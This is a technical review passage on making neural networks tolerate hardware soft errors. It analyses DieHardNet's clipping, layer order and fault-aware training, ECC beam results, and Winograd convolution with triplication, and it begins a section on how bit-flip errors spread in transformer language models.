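Here γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images, so injected faults can distort them. For example, if a channel has 10,000 values in a batch, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a fault that turns one value into 1,000 raises the variance to about 101. Normalization then shrinks every correct value to about a tenth of its proper size. If values are capped at 6 before normalization, the same fault adds less than 0.004 to the variance.

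DieHardNet therefore applies ReLU6 directly after the convolution, where faults are most likely to strike, and normalises afterwards.

The third change is fault-aware training. Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, describe the procedure for an earlier version of the network. For each batch, the program picks one layer at random and corrupts a random rectangular block of its output for 75% of the images. Each channel has a 30% chance of being affected. The program draws an error size between zero and the current epoch number, so the faults start mild and can become severe by epoch 100. With 50,000 training images, this amounts to 3.75 million injections, and training takes about 70 minutes instead of 50.

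Injecting single wrong values during training left the weights unchanged and made the network no more reliable. This is probably because one wrong value among thousands, which ReLU6 has already cut to at most 6, hardly changes the class scores. The loss is then almost the same as for a clean image, and so is the correction to the weights. A corrupted block changes the answer often enough to affect what the network learns. Training with blocks alone made networks as reliable as training with blocks, lines and single values together, so Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used only blocks. Even blocks simplify real faults. In Tung and colleagues' simulation, wrong values often recurred at regular intervals in memory instead of filling a solid rectangle.

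Training did not converge when every image contained a fault, and the highest share of faulty images that worked was 75%. The paper does not explain why, but presumably the clean images help the network learn correct features and keep the normalisation statistics close to their normal values. Stutz and colleagues' RandBET also trains on clean images, because it runs every batch both with and without faults.

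The last change, which the 2022 version lacked, is a filter for NaN values, which ReLU6 lets through.

Together, these changes lowered fault-free accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.23% to 91.31%. That is a large loss if faults are rare. Cavagnero and colleagues estimate that natural radiation causes about one error every three to four years in a modern GPU. A camera running at 30 frames per second would process over three billion frames in that time, and a loss of 0.92 percentage points would mean about 30 million more misclassified frames. But the loss may be avoidable. The 2022 version lost only 0.05 points on CIFAR-100, and Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues deliberately used simple training settings rather than aiming for the highest accuracy.

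### How much each change contributes

To separate the effects, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues corrupted convolution outputs with single, line and block errors and measured how many points of accuracy each version of the network lost.

| Version | Points lost, CIFAR-10 | Points lost, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.20 | 16.38 |
| ReLU6 | 10.60 | 13.55 |
| ReLU6 and fault-aware training | 9.35 | 11.76 |
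| ReLU6 and new layer order | 7.73 | 10.48 |
| All three | 5.92 | 7.46 |

On CIFAR-10, the three changes together save 12.3 points, of which ReLU6 alone provides 7.6. Adding fault-aware training saves only another 1.25 points, even though the test faults closely resemble the training faults. Changing the layer order saves more than twice as much as fault-aware training and requires no injected faults.

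The training also works better with the new layer order. It removed 23% of the loss that remained after ReLU6 on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100, compared with 12% and 13% with the usual order. The two changes are therefore complementary. Together they leave a loss of 5.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.46 on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.8 and 9.1 if their effects were independent.

This fits the explanation that faults injected during training distort the normalisation statistics. But the new order also helped a network trained without faults, so part of the benefit must arise when the finished network runs, probably because the cap stops an error one step earlier.

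The experiment shows that fault-aware training adds little to clipping. It does not include a network with fault-aware training and ordinary ReLU, so it does not show how much of ReLU6's protection the training would provide on its own.

Cavagnero and colleagues also found that the hardened network's weights were closer to zero than the baseline's, which would shrink errors as they pass through the network. They attribute this to fault-aware training, but the hardened network also differed from the baseline in using ReLU6 and a new layer order, either of which could have contributed.

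### Faults in individual instructions

The second simulation corrupted the GPU's instructions while the network ran. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected 2,000 faults into each version, using a mix of bit flips, random values and zeros, in either one thread or a whole warp.

| Dataset | All SDCs, baseline | All SDCs, DieHardNet | Critical SDCs, baseline | Critical SDCs, DieHardNet | Residual fraction |
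|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.35% | 44.10% | 10.65% | 0.10% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.10% | 52.98% | 10.53% | 1.80% | 17% |

DieHardNet hardly reduced the number of faults that reached the output, but far fewer of them changed the chosen class.

The paper's headline claim of up to 100 times fewer critical errors comes from the CIFAR-10 row, not from the beam. The figure is imprecise because 0.10% of 2,000 injections is only two errors, so the true improvement could be anywhere from about 30-fold to several hundredfold.

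On CIFAR-100, the improvement was about sixfold. A classifier with 100 classes probably has more pictures for which the two highest scores are close, so the small errors that remain after clipping can reverse their order. In *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in two vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same design as language models. The faults changed the answer 51.30% of the time for the images with the narrowest margins between the top two scores, and 1.49% of the time for those with the widest.

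The result also depends on the mix of faults, because a test with a larger share of single flips gives a better average. In Cavagnero and colleagues' tests of the 2022 version, single flips caused almost no wrong classifications. Random values across a warp were harder to tolerate, and the hardening reduced the critical errors they caused more than tenfold on CIFAR-10 but only 3.2-fold on CIFAR-100.

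### Results from the beam

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran the beam tests at ChipIR, a British facility whose neutron flux is roughly a million to a hundred million times the natural flux at sea level. Fifty hours there corresponded to about 570,000 years of ordinary operation. Because beam time was limited, they tested only the baseline and the complete DieHardNet, so the results do not show which of the four changes helped.

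The experiments used two NVIDIA GPUs, a Quadro P2000 from the Pascal generation and an RTX A2000 from the newer Ampere generation. Only the A2000 has ECC. The table compares critical error rates.

| GPU | ECC | Baseline's rate divided by DieHardNet's | Residual fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | Not available | 3.53 | 0.28 |
| Ampere | Off | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Ampere | On | 2.7 | 0.37 |

These gains are far smaller than those in the instruction-level test on CIFAR-10. Neutrons also hit schedulers, caches and other circuits that the injection software could not reach, and the simulated faults may have included too many easy ones.

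The beam was two centimetres wide so that it would hit the GPU's core but not the main memory beside it. The ECC comparison therefore covers registers, caches and shared memory inside the chip, but not faults in weights stored in main memory, which FT-ClipAct and its successors were designed to handle.

### Whether ECC and DieHardNet complement each other

Let *a* be the fraction of critical errors that remain with ECC alone, *b* the fraction with DieHardNet alone, and *c* the fraction with both. With ECC off, DieHardNet leaves 0.84 of the critical errors, so *b* = 0.84. With ECC on, it leaves 0.37 of those that remain with ECC alone, so *c*/*a* = 0.37. Because *c*/*a* is below *b*, *c* is below *ab*, and the two defences count as complementary. This comparison does not require the value of *a*, which the paper does not state.

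The result could still be due to chance. The paper's charts have error bars for 95% confidence, but the text gives neither the intervals nor the number of critical errors in each run. By a rough calculation, each of the four Ampere runs would need about two dozen critical errors to establish that 0.84 and 0.37 differ, assuming all four collected the same number. To establish that 0.84 differs from 1, meaning that DieHardNet helped at all without ECC, the two runs with ECC off would need about 250 each.

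Beam tests seldom collect that many. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues used the same model of GPU with ECC on, and their average neutron dose and error rates imply about 27 critical errors for a set of low-confidence images and about six for other sets. High-confidence images had 2.19 times as many critical errors as randomly chosen ones, although the simulations had found them the safest. Chance therefore probably played a large part. Low-confidence images had 7.79 times as many as random ones. The choice of test images can therefore matter more than any difference between DieHardNet and its baseline.

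Even if the difference is real, it may have little to do with which errors ECC misses. With ECC off, DieHardNet had 34.52% more tolerable SDCs than the baseline on the Ampere GPU. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute this to the NaN filter, which increased register use by 16.40% and so exposed more unprotected bits to neutrons. On the Pascal GPU, the network already occupied all the hardware, so the filter had to run after other work rather than alongside it, and the two networks' tolerable SDC rates were almost identical. Turning on ECC protected the Ampere GPU's registers, and DieHardNet's tolerable SDCs fell by 77.45%, compared with 57.51% for the baseline.

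The paper offers this explanation only for tolerable errors. It seems reasonable to infer that some of the extra hits were critical and cancelled part of DieHardNet's benefit when ECC was off. We can roughly check this by using the published percentages to work out how the tolerable rates compare in each setting.

| DieHardNet's rate divided by the baseline's | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable SDCs | 1.35 | 0.71 |
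| Critical SDCs | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Critical SDCs per tolerable SDC | 0.62 | 0.52 |

ECC makes little difference in the last row, which adjusts for how often faults reached the output at all. Most of the apparent complementarity therefore seems to come from ECC protecting the registers that the NaN filter uses. The two defences may also complement each other because ECC mainly removes single and line errors, while DieHardNet trains on block errors. The drop from 0.62 to 0.52 is in the direction this predicts, but it is too small to count as evidence with so few errors. A beam test of DieHardNet without the NaN filter would help to separate the two explanations.

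The same figures show that the 93.22% critical SDC "coverage" the paper lists for DieHardNet is not comparable with the values it lists for other methods, such as 87.50% for a checksum method also tested in a beam. The 93.22% is how much rarer DieHardNet's critical errors were than its own tolerable errors on the Ampere GPU with ECC. By that measure, the unprotected baseline would score about 87%. Compared with the baseline, DieHardNet removed 63% of critical errors on that GPU with ECC on, 16% with ECC off, and 72% on the Pascal GPU.

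### More crashes with ECC on

ECC also made the programs crash more often. On the Ampere GPU, it raised the rate of detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs) 3.13-fold for the baseline and 2.19-fold for DieHardNet. On average, 73.37% of the DUEs with ECC on occurred because ECC stops the program when it detects a double-bit error.

If that average holds for both networks, all other DUEs fell by about 17% for the baseline and 42% for DieHardNet. This agrees with a separate beam study by Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues, in which ECC reduced crashes from illegal memory addresses by up to 92% on one GPU and 98% on another. ECC often corrects a flipped address bit before the program uses the address.

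The increase varies between chips. On the older Kepler GPU, *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model* found that ECC raised the DUE rate of three networks by up to 30%. DUEs were more common than SDCs in every network it tested, so a modest percentage increase can mean many more crashes.

Some of the double-bit errors behind these crashes would have been harmless, because networks tolerate most memory errors. Clipping and fault-aware training cannot prevent these crashes, since ECC stops the program before the network can finish.

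### Later tests on vision transformers

Two later studies extend the evidence to vision transformers, and one covers the main memory that the beam missed. *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) simulated random flips in the stored weights of two small models. It combined SEC-DED with MSET, which overwrites the two lowest mantissa bits of each weight with copies of its top exponent bit. Before the network runs, a majority vote among the three copies restores that bit. This prevents most of the enormous values that clipping would otherwise have to remove.

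Without protection, accuracy dropped sharply at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁸, which is about two flips per model with 32-bit weights. SEC-DED kept accuracy high up to about 10⁻⁵, MSET up to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the two together up to 10⁻⁴. SEC-DED cannot correct two flips in the same line of memory, while MSET's vote goes wrong only if flips hit two of the three copies within a single weight. They therefore fail in different circumstances, as complementary defences should, but the highest tolerable error rates are not enough to calculate a residual fraction.

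*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* (2024) tested 12 vision transformers on two types of GPU under a neutron beam for more than 70 hours. The paper uses the results to tune MaxiMals, a method that finds and corrects corrupted values as the network runs. MaxiMals corrected 90.7% of critical failures and increased running time by at least 5.61%. DieHardNet adds no measurable running time, but it requires training the network from scratch, which takes far longer for a large vision transformer than for ResNet44.

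## Winograd convolution combined with retraining, clipping and triplication

DieHardNet changes the activation functions, layer order and training, but not the multiplications inside each convolution. Winograd convolution is a faster method that computes the same result as standard convolution with fewer multiplications, which leaves fewer operations for faults to corrupt. Xue and colleagues tested this idea by replacing standard convolution with Winograd convolution, then combined it separately with triplication, fault-aware training and clipping.

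### The same outputs from fewer multiplications

Suppose a layer slides the filter (1, 1, 1) along the inputs (1, 2, 3, 4). The first output is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and the second is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. Standard convolution multiplies each input by a filter weight before adding, so the two outputs take six multiplications.

Winograd's method needs only four. Lavin and Gray (2015), in *Fast Algorithms for Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted it to neural networks. With inputs d₀ to d₃ and filter weights g₀ to g₂, it computes these products:

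| Product | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | (d₀ − d₂) × g₀ | −2 × 1 = −2 |
| m₂ | (d₁ + d₂) × (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2 | 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 |
| m₃ | (d₂ − d₁) × (g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| m₄ | (d₁ − d₃) × g₂ | −2 × 1 = −2 |

The first output is m₁ + m₂ + m₃ = 6, and the second is m₂ − m₃ − m₄ = 9. Terms that contain only filter weights do not count towards the four multiplications, because the weights are fixed after training and an engineer can compute them once in advance.

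For images, the method works on rows and columns together. With a three-by-three filter, it computes a two-by-two block of outputs from a four-by-four input tile using 16 multiplications instead of 36, a 2.25-fold reduction. Preparing the inputs and combining the products also takes additions, but a layer can share the preparation among all its filters and the combining among all its input channels. By Lavin and Gray's formula, the total arithmetic falls about 2.1-fold for a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels.

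Winograd convolution gives the same outputs as standard convolution, so a network can switch methods without retraining. This holds for three-by-three filters that move one position at a time, and Xue and colleagues note that engineers can split larger filters and steps into operations of this form.

Larger tiles save more multiplications. A six-by-six tile gives sixteen outputs from 36 multiplications instead of 144, but this version multiplies some of its products by up to 8 in each direction when it combines them. A fault in one particular product would reach all sixteen outputs and be 64 times as large in one of them. Lavin and Gray also warn that rounding errors grow with tile size. The 2.25-fold reduction that Xue and colleagues cite comes from the smaller tile.

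### How far one faulty product reaches

If a bit flip adds 64 to m₂ in the example, the outputs become 70 and 73 instead of 6 and 9, because both use m₂. An error in m₃ also affects both outputs, raising one and lowering the other, while an error in m₁ or m₄ affects only one. In standard convolution, a faulty product affects only one output.

In the two-dimensional version, four of the sixteen products affect one output each, eight affect two, and four affect all four. The average is 2.25, which is also the factor by which Winograd reduces the number of multiplications. If every multiplication is equally likely to go wrong, Winograd and direct convolution therefore produce the same number of wrong outputs on average, but with Winograd they come from fewer faults and are clustered together.

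The clustering helps because it leaves more images without faults. For example, if standard convolution averages one faulty product per image and the faults strike at random, about 37% of images will have none. Winograd would lower the average to 0.44, leaving 64% of images with none. Whether this improves accuracy overall depends on how much more harm a cluster does than a single wrong value. A cluster of two or four neighbouring errors may not do much more damage, because a three-by-three filter in the next layer spreads even one wrong value over nine positions.

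### Injecting faults into operations

Most fault-injection tools for neural networks flip bits in the stored weights or in the outputs of neurons. These tools give the same result for both kinds of convolution. A tool corrupts the 6 in the example only after the network has computed it, so the damage does not depend on how many multiplications the computation took.

Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) confirmed this with VGG19 in *Winograd Convolution*, an earlier version of the study. When they injected faults into neuron outputs, the network was equally accurate with or without Winograd convolution. They therefore built a tool that flips bits in the result of each addition and multiplication. In those tests, the Winograd network was clearly more accurate.

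The later paper compares the tool with a simulator that models the hardware in more detail. The two gave similar accuracy losses for VGG16 after the researchers excluded faults that would crash the control logic. The tool took only 1.07 times as long as running the network with no faults.

The tool's definition of bit error rate favours Winograd. The tool counts the bits that operations produce, so a network with fewer operations receives fewer flips at the same rate. This is reasonable if real faults become rarer in proportion to the arithmetic, but the number of faults in a real chip depends on how long the computation runs and how much of the circuitry it uses.

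### Accuracy with Winograd alone

Xue and colleagues tested four image classifiers: DenseNet169 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, VGG19 on CIFAR-100 and GoogleNet on CIFAR-10. They tested each in 8-bit and 16-bit fixed-point form, raising the bit error rate from zero to 10⁻⁷. Winograd convolution improved accuracy under faults in all of them, by up to 40 percentage points. The largest gain in the 2022 version of the paper was 35 points.

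The 40-point difference occurs at the error rate most favourable to Winograd. As the error rate rises, accuracy stays almost level at first and then falls steeply. If Winograd helps only by reducing the number of faults 2.25-fold, the network can tolerate about 2.25 times the error rate for the same accuracy. Where accuracy falls steeply, this can produce a very large difference between the networks with and without Winograd. The difference is small at lower error rates, where both networks still work well, and at much higher ones, where both fail.

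The 16-bit networks were more vulnerable than the 8-bit ones. Xue and colleagues say this is because a bit flip changes a 16-bit number more on average. This is true if the 16-bit format covers a wider range of values, but if it only divides the same range into finer steps, the average change is smaller, because most of the extra bits represent tiny amounts.

To find out which operations matter most, they kept one part of the network free of faults and measured how much accuracy recovered. In VGG19, protecting a middle layer helped more than protecting one near the beginning or end, probably because the middle layers contain more multiplications. The benefit differed between layers by up to 27.21 points with standard convolution and 12.34 points with Winograd. With both methods, protecting all the multiplications helped more than protecting all the additions.

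The 2022 paper attributes the last result to errors in the inputs to multiplications. If a flip adds 64 to a number that the network then multiplies by 20, the error grows to 1,280, whereas in an addition it stays at 64. This explanation is sound for real hardware, but it does not fully account for the simulated result, because the tool flips bits in the results of operations, after the multiplication has taken place.

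Engineers can instead use the extra tolerance to save energy by lowering the chip's voltage. In the 2022 simulations, running Winograd at a voltage chosen for it used 7.19% less energy on average than running it at the voltage chosen for standard convolution, with the same limit on accuracy loss. A chip that runs this close to the accuracy limit has less tolerance left for soft errors.

### Fewer operations to triplicate

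Triple modular redundancy takes less computation with Winograd because there are fewer operations to repeat. Triplicating all 16 multiplications of a tile makes 48, a third more than the 36 of unprotected standard convolution. Duplicating them makes 32, so a network that switched to Winograd could run every multiplication twice and still do fewer than before. A network that already uses Winograd for speed would do two or three times as many multiplications as it does now.

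Xue and colleagues reduced the overhead further by triplicating only some of the operations. Their fine-grained method has four steps:

1. Divide all the network's operations into segments of equal size.
2. Protect one segment at a time, inject faults into the rest, and record how much accuracy improves.
3. Rank the segments by that improvement.
4. Triplicate segments from the top of the list until the network reaches its target accuracy.

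They applied it to the 16-bit VGG19, which is 72.6% accurate without faults, at an error rate high enough to cause a 30% loss of accuracy, with a target accuracy of 70%. They counted an 8-bit multiplication as 6.67 additions. The table shows the average overhead for segments between 0.1% and 5% of the network. The last figure is based on reading the "further" reduction of 17.24% as relative to the row above it, as in the 2022 paper.

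| Convolution | Segments chosen for | Overhead of triplication |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 100% |
| Winograd | Standard | 44% |
| Winograd | Winograd | about 37% |

The first saving, 55.77%, is almost exactly the share of multiplications that Winograd removes (20 out of 36, or 55.56%), so it would arise even if Winograd made the network no more resilient. Only the further 17.24% reflects greater resilience, because the Winograd network reaches the target with fewer protected segments. This further saving, which comes from choosing the segments for Winograd, was slightly larger, at 20%, when the target was lowered to 45%.

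The fine-grained method reduced the overhead by between 3.84% and 15.3% compared with triplicating whole layers. Segments smaller than about 1% of the network brought little further benefit. They also require a lot of testing, since segments of 0.1% need about a thousand separate rounds of fault injection before the program can rank them.

Xue and colleagues suggest that Winograd convolution also makes it easier to triplicate multiplications without triplicating additions, because it separates the two more than standard convolution does. But Lavin and Gray show that a layer still has to sum the products from all its input channels, which is done efficiently with an ordinary matrix multiplication. Most of the arithmetic therefore still alternates between multiplying and adding.

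Kao, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined Winograd with two copies instead of three. Their method uses an AN code, which multiplies every number by a fixed constant, so any result not divisible by that constant must be wrong. Each copy can therefore detect most of its own errors, and when one does, the system can use the other copy. With tiles that produce 32-by-32 outputs, they report 75% fewer multiplications. This figure appears to include both copies, because each copy needs 1,156 multiplications per tile and the total of 2,312 is about a quarter of the 9,216 that standard convolution needs.

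### Choosing what to protect for each image

The fine-grained method chooses which segments to protect before the network is deployed, and uses the same choice for every image. But the tests on vision transformers showed that some images are much easier to misclassify than others. *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore chooses what to protect for each image as it arrives.

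They use a small graph neural network to label the image and each of the main network's layers as vulnerable or not. A graph neural network works on linked items, which here are the image and the layers, and the links show which layer feeds which. Its training labels come from fault-injection experiments, in which an item counts as vulnerable if faults in it reduce accuracy by more than the average amount. They injected the faults with *MRFI* (2023), an open-source tool that can corrupt a network at several levels of detail.

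The scheme was tested with checksums, not with triplication or Winograd convolution. Strict checks on only the vulnerable parts gave nearly the same accuracy as checks on everything, with 59.19% fewer extra operations on average. The reduction was 42.12% compared with checking a fixed set of layers.

The saving in running time was much smaller, because checksums on every layer are already fairly quick. A large vision transformer took 48 milliseconds to process an image without protection. Checking every layer added 2.74 milliseconds, while the adaptive scheme added 1.17, including the time to run the small network, so the adaptive scheme reduced the total by only 3%. It could save more with triplication, where unnecessary protection adds far more computation.

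### Retraining and Winograd

Xue and colleagues next compared standard and Winograd convolution in networks that had undergone fault-aware retraining. Winograd improved accuracy by about as much as it did in networks without that retraining. They concluded that the two effects are "roughly" orthogonal, meaning that neither reduces the other's benefit.

This is plausible, since Winograd reduces the number of faults while training changes how the network responds to those that occur. But if Winograd adds as many points of accuracy with retraining as without it, the two defences are more than independent. Suppose a network is 72% accurate without faults and 40% accurate with them, and Winograd raises the 40% to 56%, recovering half of the 32 lost points. If retraining alone raises accuracy to 50% and Winograd adds another 16 points, it recovers 16 of the remaining 22. Winograd would then be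 more effective in the retrained network, so the two defences would be complementary by the definitions used earlier.

The paper plots these results but gives no accuracies in the text, so "comparable" gains could differ by several points. The evidence suggests that the two do not overlap much, but it is too imprecise to show that they reinforce each other.

### Clipping and the ceiling effect

With clipped activations, Winograd convolution still improved accuracy in every test, but by less than it did without clipping. Xue and colleagues suggest that clipping had already removed most of the damage, leaving little for Winograd to improve. The gain can shrink even if the two methods don't prevent the same damage, because accuracy cannot rise above its fault-free level (a ceiling effect).

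An invented example with the same network, which is 72% accurate without faults, shows how it arises:

| | Standard convolution | Winograd | Gain | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 40% | 56% | 16 points | 16 of 32, or half |
| Clipping | 64% | 68% | 4 points | 4 of 8, or half |

Winograd convolution halves the accuracy loss in both rows, although it gains four times as many points without clipping. The residual fraction is 0.5 for Winograd, 8/32 = 0.25 for clipping, and 4/32 = 0.125 for both together. Since 0.125 is exactly 0.5 × 0.25, the two defences are independent. If Winograd had raised the clipped network's accuracy only to 65%, the combined residual fraction would have been 7/32, or about 0.22, and the defences would have overlapped.

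A smaller gain in points therefore does not show that clipping weakens Winograd's effect. A better test would be to find the error rate at which accuracy falls to, say, 60%, and compare the factors by which Winograd raises that rate with and without clipping. An error rate has no ceiling, so if the factor were the same in both cases, clipping would not have weakened the effect.

### Faults inside a graphics processor

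Results from a GPU suggest that some of the overlap is real. In *Analyzing the Reliability of Alternative Convolution Implementations for Deep Learning Applications*, Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2023) compared Winograd with standard convolution carried out as a matrix multiplication, and with a method based on Fourier transforms, which was the most easily corrupted. For each method, they injected 16,000 faults into single threads and 16,000 into whole warps of 32 threads. They then simulated the observed errors in three classifiers.

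Winograd convolution did worse than matrix multiplication per injected fault. A fault in a single thread corrupted the layer's output 29% of the time with Winograd and 24% of the time with matrix multiplication. The corruption also spread further with Winograd, where only 23% of the corrupted outputs had just one wrong value, compared with 76% for matrix multiplication, in which each thread computes one output value.

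The share of faults that cause a wrong classification is the chance that a fault corrupts the layer multiplied by the chance that the corruption changes the answer. The last column shows how many times fewer faults would have to occur with Winograd for it to do as well as matrix multiplication.

| Fault | Network | Matrix multiplication | Winograd | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thread | LeNet | 4.8% | 12.7% | 2.6 |
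| One thread | AlexNet | 8.7% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
| One thread | ResNet | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.7 |
| Whole warp | LeNet | 24.5% | 33.6% | 1.4 |
| Whole warp | AlexNet | 25.0% | 35.3% | 1.4 |
| Whole warp | ResNet | 22.8% | 33.1% | 1.5 |

If the number of faults is proportional to the number of multiplications, Winograd has 2.25 times fewer faults and does better in every row except the first. This agrees with Xue and colleagues, though the advantage is much smaller than the reduction in faults. If Winograd runs only 1.5 times as fast on a particular GPU, and uses as much of the chip while it runs, most of the advantage disappears. Bolchini and colleagues did not measure running times, so their conclusion that matrix multiplication is the most resilient method holds per fault, not per image.

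Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Compiler Optimizations on GPUs Reliability*, ran matrix multiplications on a GPU under a neutron beam. The optimised program had a higher error rate than the unoptimised one, but it was so much faster that it still produced a larger amount of correct data.

Bolchini and colleagues also simulated clipping and reported how often each error pattern still caused a wrong answer. With clipping, a single wrong value changed the answer only about 2% of the time. Clipping was much less effective against the scattered patterns that are common with Winograd. In one of these patterns, errors run through many channels and spread across at least one of them. This pattern made up 59% of Winograd's corrupted outputs under warp faults and still changed the answer 38% of the time.

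Weighting these rates by how often each pattern occurred gives a rough estimate of how well clipping works with each method. The table shows how often a corrupted layer led to a wrong class, averaged over the three networks.

| Fault | Method | No clipping | Clipping | Residual fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thread | Matrix multiplication | 28% | 5% | 0.19 |
| One thread | Winograd | 44% | 14% | 0.32 |
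| Whole warp | Matrix multiplication | 80% | 28% | 0.35 |
| Whole warp | Winograd | 92% | 45% | 0.48 |

For both kinds of fault, clipping leaves a larger share of the errors with Winograd convolution than without it. The residual fraction is relative to each network's own errors before clipping, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the difference.

With clipping, Winograd convolution therefore has to reduce the number of faults by more to be as reliable as standard convolution. For faults in one thread, the average reduction needed is 1.9-fold without clipping and 3.3-fold with it. For warp faults, it rises from 1.4-fold to 2.0-fold. If Winograd reduces the number of faults 2.25-fold, adding it to a clipped network makes the network slightly more reliable against warp faults but less reliable against faults in one thread.

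Xue and colleagues found no such harm, probably because of how they injected faults. Their tool corrupts one addition or multiplication at a time, so a faulty product reaches at most four outputs in one channel. In the GPU's version of Winograd, a single thread seems to handle numbers that contribute to many more outputs. The estimate is less certain for larger networks because it averages over LeNet, AlexNet and ResNet, two of which are small or old.

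### Faults outside the arithmetic

Xue and colleagues simulated faults only in the arithmetic of convolution layers, so their experiments had no crashes, which are common when faults occur elsewhere. Esposito and colleagues found that permanent faults in a GPU's registers caused detected unrecoverable errors in up to 47.5% of runs, mostly through illegal memory addresses, while faults injected into the weights caused none.

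The level at which faults are injected can also change which defence looks best. When Esposito and colleagues flipped bits in MobileNetV2's weights at an error rate of 10⁻⁵, switching to ReLU6 gave the highest accuracy (81.63%, against 69.37% with Ranger). Ranger did best when they corrupted the arithmetic units instead. Injecting faults into individual operations is more detailed than flipping bits in weights, but it still leaves out faults in registers and schedulers.

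Xue and colleagues also did not test clipping, retraining and Winograd convolution together. DieHardNet's training worked better with its activation cap in a different place, so results for pairs of defences may not predict how all three would behave. The faults injected during training might also need to change, because Winograd convolution produces clusters of wrong values instead of the single wrong values that standard convolution produces.

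Winograd convolution could increase the risk from memory faults. If the filters are transformed before they are stored, each three-by-three filter becomes a four-by-four grid, which takes 16 numbers instead of 9. At a given bit error rate, the stored filters would then contain 78% more flipped bits, and each faulty number would affect every tile that uses it. ECC would correct most of these flips, so it is more useful in a network that uses Winograd.

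## FT2 and ReaLM: value limits and checksums in language models

Value limits and checksums carry over to language models, which consist mainly of matrix multiplications and the activations that pass between them. Winograd convolution does not help, because a typical language model has no convolutions to speed up. Errors also spread differently in the transformer, the architecture that language models use, than in a convolutional network.

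### How an error travels through a transformer

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which a series of blocks updates in turn. Each block begins with attention, which lets a token use information from the tokens before it. Matrix multiplications turn every hidden state into a query (Q), a key (K) and a value (V). The model multiplies a token's query by the keys to get scores, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The model then uses these weights to average the values and passes the result through an output layer (O).

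The feed-forward network after attention, called the MLP, expands each hidden state, applies an activation function and shrinks the result. In OPT models, the MLP's two layers are FC1 and FC2. In Llama models, the Gate and Up layers expand the hidden state and the Down layer shrinks the result.

If a fault corrupts one token's value, the error reaches every later token that gives it attention weight. The model keeps keys and values in memory (the KV cache) to avoid recomputing them, so the corrupted value stays there for the rest of the answer. A corrupted score usually does less harm, because softmax keeps every attention weight between 0 and 1.

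Residual connections add the input of each attention or MLP step to its output, so an error in the O or Down layer enters a running total that all later blocks use. Normalisation divides this total by its typical size before each step, so one very large value shrinks all the correct ones. A similar problem occurred in DieHardNet only during training, because a trained classifier normalises with fixed statistics. A transformer recomputes these statistics for every token, so the problem also occurs at inference.

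A language model generates one token at a time and reads each new token before choosing the next. If a fault changes one token, the rest of the answer builds on the mistake, even if no more faults occur.

### Which layers, bits and tasks are most vulnerable

Chai and colleagues measured how often an error in each component's output changed the generated text. The most vulnerable component was the final layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. As in an image classifier, no later layer can mask an error in these scores. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of errors in the final layer changed the text, compared with roughly 3% to 6% for attention and MLP layers across the models tested and generally less than 2% for normalisation.

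Within the blocks, the Down layer is especially sensitive to faults. Huang and colleagues injected computation faults into the last block of three models answering yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). Faults in the Down layer lowered Phi's accuracy from 84.00% to 76.78% and DeepSeek's from 82.13% to 72.13%. The researchers attribute these drops to the layer reducing many numbers to few, which concentrates the error.

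In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that O was as vulnerable as Down and FC2, and they attribute this to normalisation. These layers' outputs are added to the running total, where one huge number distorts all the others at the next normalisation step. This explanation also covers O, which does not shrink anything. It is consistent with the low vulnerability that Chai and colleagues measured for normalisation, because they counted errors arising in its output, not errors entering it from elsewhere.

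Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when faults hit the last three or four blocks, while Xie and colleagues found the early blocks more vulnerable. The timing of the faults may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues injected these faults while the model processed only the last token of the prompt, so an error in an early block could not reach the other prompt tokens, and many later blocks could dilute it. Xie and colleagues injected errors while the model read the whole prompt, so attention could spread an error from an early block to many tokens.

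The top exponent bit is again the most dangerous. In 16-bit floating point (FP16), flipping this bit lowered Phi's accuracy on BoolQ to 62.79%, while flipping any other bit left accuracy at 80.46% or higher. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best with quantised integers, followed by FP16, 32-bit floating point and BF16. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so the worst flip multiplies a number by 65,536, compared with 2¹²⁸ in BF16.

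Differences between tasks are harder to interpret, because simulating faults in individual instructions is so slow that Chai and colleagues used only one example for each task. After eight faults, some models still solved a school maths problem about 60% of the time, while GPT2's success rate on a passage of ordinary text fell from 68.6% with one fault to below 10% with eight. Huang and colleagues found that a fault's effect also depends on when it occurs within an answer. In a sample maths solution, faults hardly affected accuracy at most steps but lowered it by up to 10% at two of them, probably because the tokens at those steps carried numbers or parts of the reasoning.

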